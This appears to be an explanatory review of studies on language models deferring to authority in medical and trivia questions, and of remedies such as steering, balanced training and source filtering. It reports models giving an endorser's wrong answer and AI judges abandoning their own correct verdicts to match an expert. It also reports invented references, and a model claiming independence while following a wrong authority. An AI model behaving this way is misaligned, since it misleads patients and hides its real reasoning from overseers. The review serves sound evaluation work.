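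The evidence is indirect, because nobody in the experiment corrected the model. Qwen3-8B was also barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. A more direct test would start with a wrong estimate from the model, then have a clinician supply the right one, with and without reasons.

### False balance between treatments

*Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2023) gives an early example of false balance. The researchers asked ChatGPT 100 questions about whether a treatment works. It was right 80% of the time when it had to answer yes or no, but only 33% of the time when it could also answer "unsure", because they counted "unsure" as wrong.

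ChatGPT never answered no about a treatment that works, but it answered "unsure" about most of those that don't. When asked whether vinegar dissolves a fish bone stuck in the throat, it said it was unsure and that vinegar might help. The right answer was no, and swallowing vinegar can be dangerous. ChatGPT could give the right answer to most of these questions when it had to choose, so it could have given a more informative answer in at least some of the cases where it said it was unsure.

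Tiller and colleagues published a larger audit in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025 they had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten in each of five fields. Two experts in each field rated the answers. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

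CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the chatbots' answers were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). The researchers compared the fields using z-scores, where a negative score means fewer problems than expected if problems were spread at random, and a positive score means more.

| Field | Mean z-score |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 |
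| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

These scores only compare the fields with one another, so a good score for cancer doesn't mean the cancer answers were safe. HealthDay (2026) reports that when the researchers asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, the chatbots often said these were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some answers pointed to clinics that offer them. An answer could reasonably suggest acupuncture for side effects during chemotherapy, but listing it as an alternative could lead someone to refuse a treatment that might save her life.

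The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. The press release calls Grok's 58% "highly problematic", but this is probably a mistake, because Grok would then have given 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers from all five chatbots.

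Open-ended questions produced 40 of those 49 answers, so a tester who uses only multiple-choice questions would miss much of the problem. A model can pick "chemotherapy" from four options and still answer a patient's open-ended question with a paragraph that makes a special diet sound nearly as good.

The 49.6% combines false balance with other faults, such as errors and missing information, so it doesn't measure under-trust. The researchers also worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. A chatbot that recommended an unproven remedy might have been agreeing with the assumption in the question, which is closer to sycophancy. ScienceAlert notes that the audit tested the free versions from early 2025, which developers have since replaced.

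Later audits are narrower. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four products on 11 questions each about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18%) contained something inaccurate or misleading, and none was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested answers about a skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of its references, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

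The fall from 50% to 18% is weak evidence of progress because the audits aren't comparable. The wrist audit used different criteria, and few websites sell miracle cures for wrist injuries. The best way to measure progress would be to put the original 250 prompts to current models and have the same experts rate the old and new answers without knowing which year each came from.

### One score for both errors

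A developer who tries to reduce over-trust needs to know whether the model has begun to under-trust instead, which a combined score can show. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly (70%) on its own. When a source endorses a wrong answer to every question, the model changes 56 of its 140 right answers to wrong ones, a harmful flip rate of 40%. When the source endorses the right answer every time, the model corrects 45 of its 60 wrong answers, a useful correction rate of 75%. Assume that right endorsements never make a right answer wrong, and that wrong endorsements never make a wrong answer right.

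The model then gets 140 + 45 = 185 questions right when the source is right, or 92.5%. It gets 140 − 56 = 84 right when the source is wrong, or 42%. Real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the two figures need weighting:

*combined accuracy = r × 92.5% + (1 − r) × 42%*

In this formula, r is the share of questions on which the source is right. With a source that is right 90% of the time, the model scores about 87%, which is 17 points better than it does alone. With a source that is right half the time, it scores about 67%, slightly worse than alone. With a gain of 22.5 points and a loss of 28, the earlier formula gives:

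*break-even accuracy = 28 ÷ (22.5 + 28), or about 55%*

The table compares this model with two others that also get 140 right alone. The stubborn model rarely changes an answer, and the copying model always adopts the source's answer.

| Model | Harmful flips | Useful corrections | Accuracy, source right 90% | Accuracy, source right 50% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 56 of 140 | 45 of 60 | 87% | 67% | 55% |
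| Stubborn | 7 of 140 | 6 of 60 | 72% | 70% | 54% |
| Copying | 140 of 140 | 60 of 60 | 90% | 50% | 70% |

If testers reported only harmful flips, the stubborn model would rank first, with a rate of 5% against 40% for the example model. Yet with a source that is right 90% of the time, the stubborn model would give about 30 more wrong answers in every 200. Reporting only useful corrections would favour the copying model, which is no more accurate than its source, even when the source is poor. Testers therefore have to report both harmful flips and useful corrections, along with the model's accuracy without the source.

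The example and stubborn models break even at almost the same point but differ by 15 points with a good source. The example model does better than the stubborn one whenever the source is right more than about 56% of the time. It is therefore more informative to report the combined accuracy for several values of r, including the best available estimate for the sources the assistant will meet.

The two assumptions are not always true. For example, some models lost accuracy when a first-year medical student endorsed the right answer. A tester can avoid the assumptions by measuring the 92.5% and the 42% directly instead of calculating them from the flips.

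The score is also lower if the source and the model tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose the source is right on 98% of the questions the model gets right on its own but only 71% of the others, so its overall accuracy is still about 90%. The example model's score then falls from 87% to about 85%.

Corrections are harder to measure precisely than flips, because good models make few mistakes to correct. If a model corrects 45 of 60 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from about 63% to 84%. A model that got 95% of 200 questions right on its own would leave only ten wrong answers, too few to measure under-trust precisely. The tester would need harder questions, or questions on which the guidelines changed after the model's training ended.

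## Reducing wrong deference without losing useful trust

A developer who finds that a model repeats physicians' mistakes could retrain it, change its prompt, restrict its sources or alter its internal calculations while it runs. Any of these changes can also make the model reject valid corrections, and only some published tests checked for that.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every fragment of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. The last layer's activations determine what the model writes next. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something from the activations, such as which option is correct. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it.

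Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's parameters. Researchers might average the activations over many prompts that contain an endorsement, then subtract the average over prompts without one. The result is a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases that they can add to the activations or remove from them. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers cannot try it on closed models such as GPT-5.4.

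### Where the endorsed answer takes over

Joswin and colleagues took the three models whose MedQA answers had shifted with the endorser's rank and applied each model's final step to the activations of earlier layers. This shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. On questions that a physician's wrong endorsement had flipped, the early layers looked much the same with and without the endorsement. The endorsed answer stayed at least five percentage points ahead of the right one from layer 17 of 32 onwards in Llama, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen. The paper calls these layers late, which fits Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's switch comes about halfway through the model.

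The endorsement may have had an effect before that point, because this method only detects information in the form the final step uses. An earlier layer could hold "a physician chose B" in another form.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the right option from prompts without an endorsement, and applied them to prompts with one. On questions where the physician's endorsement had flipped Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. On questions where Gemma kept its answer, their accuracy remained almost perfect. The other two models showed the same pattern, and the paper concludes that authority erases the right answer from the model's internal representations.

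"Erases" is too strong. The probes' 5% accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were mostly picking another option, presumably the endorsed one. We would expect this if the probes had learned to detect the letter the model was about to give. When a model answers correctly, that letter is also the right one, so a probe can succeed in training by detecting either.

The right answer could also have survived in a form that the probes weren't trained to detect. The researchers tried to rule this out with a more flexible kind of probe, but they trained that only on prompts without endorsements too. Training new probes on the flipped prompts would be a better test. The published probes also covered only the last fragment of each prompt. The endorsement came after the question and the options, and in these models later text cannot change the activations of earlier text, so whatever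 the model had computed from the question and options was still present in those earlier activations.

The models' written reasoning is also evidence against erasure. In the case of the patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma wrote the same correct reasoning with and without the endorsement, and only its final choice changed, so it is very unlikely to have lost the facts in that reasoning.

In another case, Qwen's explanation changed along with its answer. A newborn was vomiting and his nappies smelled of caramel. Without an endorsement, Qwen correctly recognised maple syrup urine disease. When a physician endorsed the treatment for phenylketonuria, a different disorder, Qwen claimed the smell was a sign of that disorder. A careful reader could notice that Gemma's choice contradicted its reasoning, but Qwen's explanation fits its wrong answer. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations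 and did not count how often each kind occurs.

### Removing an authority direction

Kumar and Chopra used steering to reduce deference to a "verified source" in trivia questions. They averaged the change in activations that an endorsement caused, using right and wrong endorsements equally, and then removed that direction:

*h′ = h − (h · v) v*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction scaled to a length of one, and *h · v* measures how far the activations point along *v*. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer that the source endorsed. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The researchers used the trivia direction on it without adjustment.

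| Model | Trivia, before → after | PIQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

Steering almost solved the problem in Qwen3.5 but had almost no effect in Gemma-4. The steering direction for Gemma-4 seemed to track whether the prompt contained an endorsement, but not whether the model would follow it.

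The results for the middle three models may be too favourable. The scoring software counted some answers as recoveries even though the model gave the wrong answer in its sentence and then added the right one after an answer marker. OLMo-3.1, for example, wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959 and then appended 1961. The researchers also chose the layers that gave the largest effects. On held-out trivia questions, Qwen3.5's rate was 6.6%, so its improvement doesn't seem to depend on that choice.

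Kumar and Chopra also compared deference to a source with agreement with a user who claims expertise. They fitted a direction to each behavior and removed the two directions one at a time. The table shows the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
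| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the direction for one kind of deference, to users or to sources, mainly affected that kind. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are nearly parallel in all three models, so the difference probably lies in a small component. These results support the behavioural evidence that fixing sycophancy may leave deference to sources almost unchanged.

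The researchers checked for side effects with two non-medical tests, giving each model 300 general knowledge and reasoning questions and 200 school mathematics problems. They detected no loss of accuracy, but these samples are small. Qwen3.5's mathematics score fell by 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 13.6 to a gain of 5.7.

The steering experiments did not test whether the steered models still accept correct answers from a source. They may not, because correct endorsements helped define the steering direction. Qwen3.5 got about a quarter of the trivia questions wrong on its own. If steering makes it ignore sources in general, it would keep many of those errors even when given a reliable source.

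### Why an averaged direction failed in one study

Joswin and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about averaged directions. For each question where the physician's endorsement had changed the model's answer, they subtracted the activations without the endorsement from those with it, at the layer where the endorsed answer took over. Adding this difference to the plain prompt's activations produced the endorsed answer 63–82% of the time. Adding the average difference across these questions did so at most 7% of the time, no better than a random direction. They say this rules out simple steering as a remedy.

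The high figure is less surprising than it looks, because adding the difference to the plain activations gives the activations from the physician's prompt, including whatever marks the letter she endorsed. Averaging across questions mixes those where she endorsed A with those where she endorsed B, C or D, so the average cannot indicate any particular letter.

The answer format matters for the same reason. Kumar and Chopra listed only two answers, so any shift away from the right one led to the endorsed one. Adding their averaged direction to plain prompts flipped 16% to 59% of right answers across four models. With four options, a shift counts only if the model picks one specific wrong answer.

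The two studies also tested different operations. A remedy has to stop a model from deferring when the prompt contains an endorsement, but Joswin and colleagues report only the effects of adding directions. Removing a direction could stop a model from deferring even if adding that direction alone cannot make it defer.

One result from Joswin and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They also averaged the difference between physician and student prompts and added it to prompts in which a student or resident had endorsed an answer. This time the endorsed letter was already in the prompt, yet the average still had almost no effect. They intervened at a layer where the choice was already changing, which may have been too late for a general signal about authority to matter, whereas Kumar and Chopra steered Qwen3.5 at layer 5 of 64. The two studies also used different models. Separating these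 explanations would require adding and removing both kinds of direction at early and late layers of one model, using the same medical questions.

Steering with an average direction has worked on medical questions in at least one case. Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers in the styles of an expert and a novice, without naming either, and used the average difference in activations as the direction. Subtracting it brought accuracy on medical exam questions back towards its normal level when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. This worked best in the middle layers, which fits the explanation based on depth. However, the direction may partly capture formality, because the novice answers are chatty. Also, one example listed under medicine is about neural networks. The published steering results cover only wrong endorsements, so they don't show how steering affected useful corrections.

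### Training on right and wrong endorsements

Training can include useful corrections from the start. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each question came with a claim, such as "90% of people choose X", that was right half the time. The model earned points for every right answer. When the claim was wrong, the model earned extra points for resisting it and lost points for following it. When the claim was right, the model lost points for a wrong answer but earned nothing extra for agreeing. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on test questions with two options.

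| Claim added to the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority, right | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Majority, wrong | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Authority, right | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Authority, wrong | 73.1% | 75.6% |

For claims about a majority, the result of training is close to what a developer would want. Compared with the plain question, a wrong claim lowered the model's score by 6.9 points before training and by 1.1 points after. A right claim still raised the score by 7.5 points after training.

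The training included no claims from authorities, such as "Research shows X is correct", and its benefits carried over to them poorly. A wrong authority claim lowered the score by 3.9 points before training and 8.8 after, because the model improved more on plain questions than on questions with such claims. On MedQA, the loss fell from 33 points to 26, which is still large. The main MedQA results cover only wrong claims. According to the paper, the trained model did not reject legitimate authority in a separate test, but broader checks are needed.

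Training only on wrong claims did much worse. When the claims were right, the share of answers that stayed the same fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, apparently because the model had learned to oppose the majority. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found the same problem in conversations. Models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good arguments, and those trained only to accept it became worse at resisting bad ones. Only balanced training improved both abilities.

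Balanced training data need not have endorsers who are right exactly half the time. Wang and colleagues chose that ratio because, in a test with two options, the best policy is to ignore a claim that is right half the time. Physicians are right more often than that on most questions, so a model that learned to ignore them would trust them too little. It would make more sense to train a medical assistant with endorsers who are right about as often as their real counterparts, so that it can learn how much weight each deserves. The developer would need good accuracy figures for each kind of endorser and would have to update them.

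Wang and colleagues also trained models to imitate examples of independent reasoning. In a sample of 50 answers from these models, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant subject knowledge. In one answer, the model wrote that external authority should not influence its judgement and then chose the authority's wrong option. Testers should therefore score a model's choices rather than its claims of independence.

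### Warnings in the prompt

A warning about bias is easy to add to a prompt, but it can reduce accuracy. Prompts telling Wang and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-4B to avoid bias cut its accuracy on plain validation questions from 66.2% to 40.9%. On the test questions, accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%. Since 40.9% is below chance with two options, some of the first drop may have come from answers the scoring software couldn't parse.

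Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured both kinds of error more directly. They studied AI judges, models that check whether another AI system has completed a task, such as moving 200 rows into a new database. The judges could inspect the work themselves, but their prompt included a claim that a domain expert had already reviewed it and reached a verdict. The table shows how four remedies changed the effect of that claim on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

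| Remedy | Harmful flips | Useful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist requiring evidence for each point | 16% | 19% |
| A second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The instruction not to defer prevented the most harmful flips, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the expert is right. For a judge that is right 80% of the time on its own, the instruction saves about 10 correct verdicts per 100 cases where the expert is wrong, and loses between three and four corrections per 100 cases where the expert is right. It therefore helps overall only if the expert is right less than about 74% of the time, assuming the expert is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the judge finds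 hard.

These were mostly software tasks, so the figures may not apply to medicine. The researchers also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of misleading note the judge would receive, which probably made it more effective than a general warning would be.

### Answering before reading the endorsement

A developer can leave the physician's opinion out of the first prompt and have the model answer the question and state its confidence. The developer then gives the opinion in a second prompt and asks whether the answer should change. The first response provides an estimate of the model's belief before it sees the opinion, which the probability calculation needs. With good figures for physicians' accuracy, software could do that calculation instead of the model.

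Even if the model does the second step, it may still defer to the expert. Brown and colleagues found that in 67–75% of the harmful flips by two Claude judges, the judge had stated the right conclusion in its own words and then overrode it to match the expert. This suggests that working out the right answer is not enough to make a model keep it, but it is only indirect evidence about answering first, because those judges had seen the note from the start.

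Brown and colleagues did not test this order, so their figures don't measure how many useful corrections it would preserve. It would preserve none if the software always kept the first answer. The software must also keep the facts when it removes opinions. When a user writes "my doctor says it's a clot because my calf is four centimetres thicker", the first prompt should include the measurement but not the diagnosis.

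### Hiding the source's name

Another option is to show the model a claim without saying who made it. Kumar and Chopra's experiment on wording gives some idea of the effect. Gemma-4 gave wrong answers about 21% of the time when a note described a wrong answer as "strongly suggested" without naming a source, and about 67% of the time when the note mentioned a verified source. Kumar and Chopra did not run the same comparison with right answers.

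Hiding who endorsed an answer would probably prevent many useful corrections. In the tests by Mammen and colleagues, a physician's endorsement of the right answer raised Gemma-2's accuracy on MedQA by 27.3 points, while a resident's raised it by only 6.7. Endorsements of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 22.5 points when they came from the physician and 3.8 when they came from the resident. If Gemma-2 treated an unnamed endorser like the resident, hiding the physician's title would lower accuracy by 20.6 points when she is right and raise it by 18.7 when she is wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only if she were right less than about 48% of the time.

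It makes sense to hide details that are weak evidence of accuracy, such as follower counts or the word "verified" when nobody has checked the claim, but to keep a document's publisher and date visible. The model needs both to check whether a newer guideline has replaced the document.

### Limiting retrieval to approved sites

A list of approved sites keeps many false claims out of the prompt, including most of what an anonymous hoaxer could publish, but it doesn't change how the model treats the claims that get through. When Kumar and Chopra put a wrong endorsement in a block labelled as a retrieved document, four models gave the wrong answer 41% to 70% of the time. Removing the source direction lowered those rates by 22 to 31 percentage points at the best settings. The researchers inserted the text themselves, so the test didn't measure how often a search restricted to approved sites would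 return a wrong claim.

The list also blocks useful corrections from unlisted sites. In early 2015, a list containing only US guidelines would have excluded the LEAP trial. America.gov gave outdated advice on hepatitis B even though it was restricted to official sources. A medical list should therefore include journals, systematic reviews and foreign health agencies. The assistant should also be able to follow a reference from an unapproved page to an approved one.

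A list of approved sources doesn't affect what users type or paste. To measure the list's drawbacks, a tester could build a private search index with some wrong claims on approved pages and some right ones on unapproved pages. The tester would then count how often the assistant switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it fails to correct a wrong answer, with and without the list.
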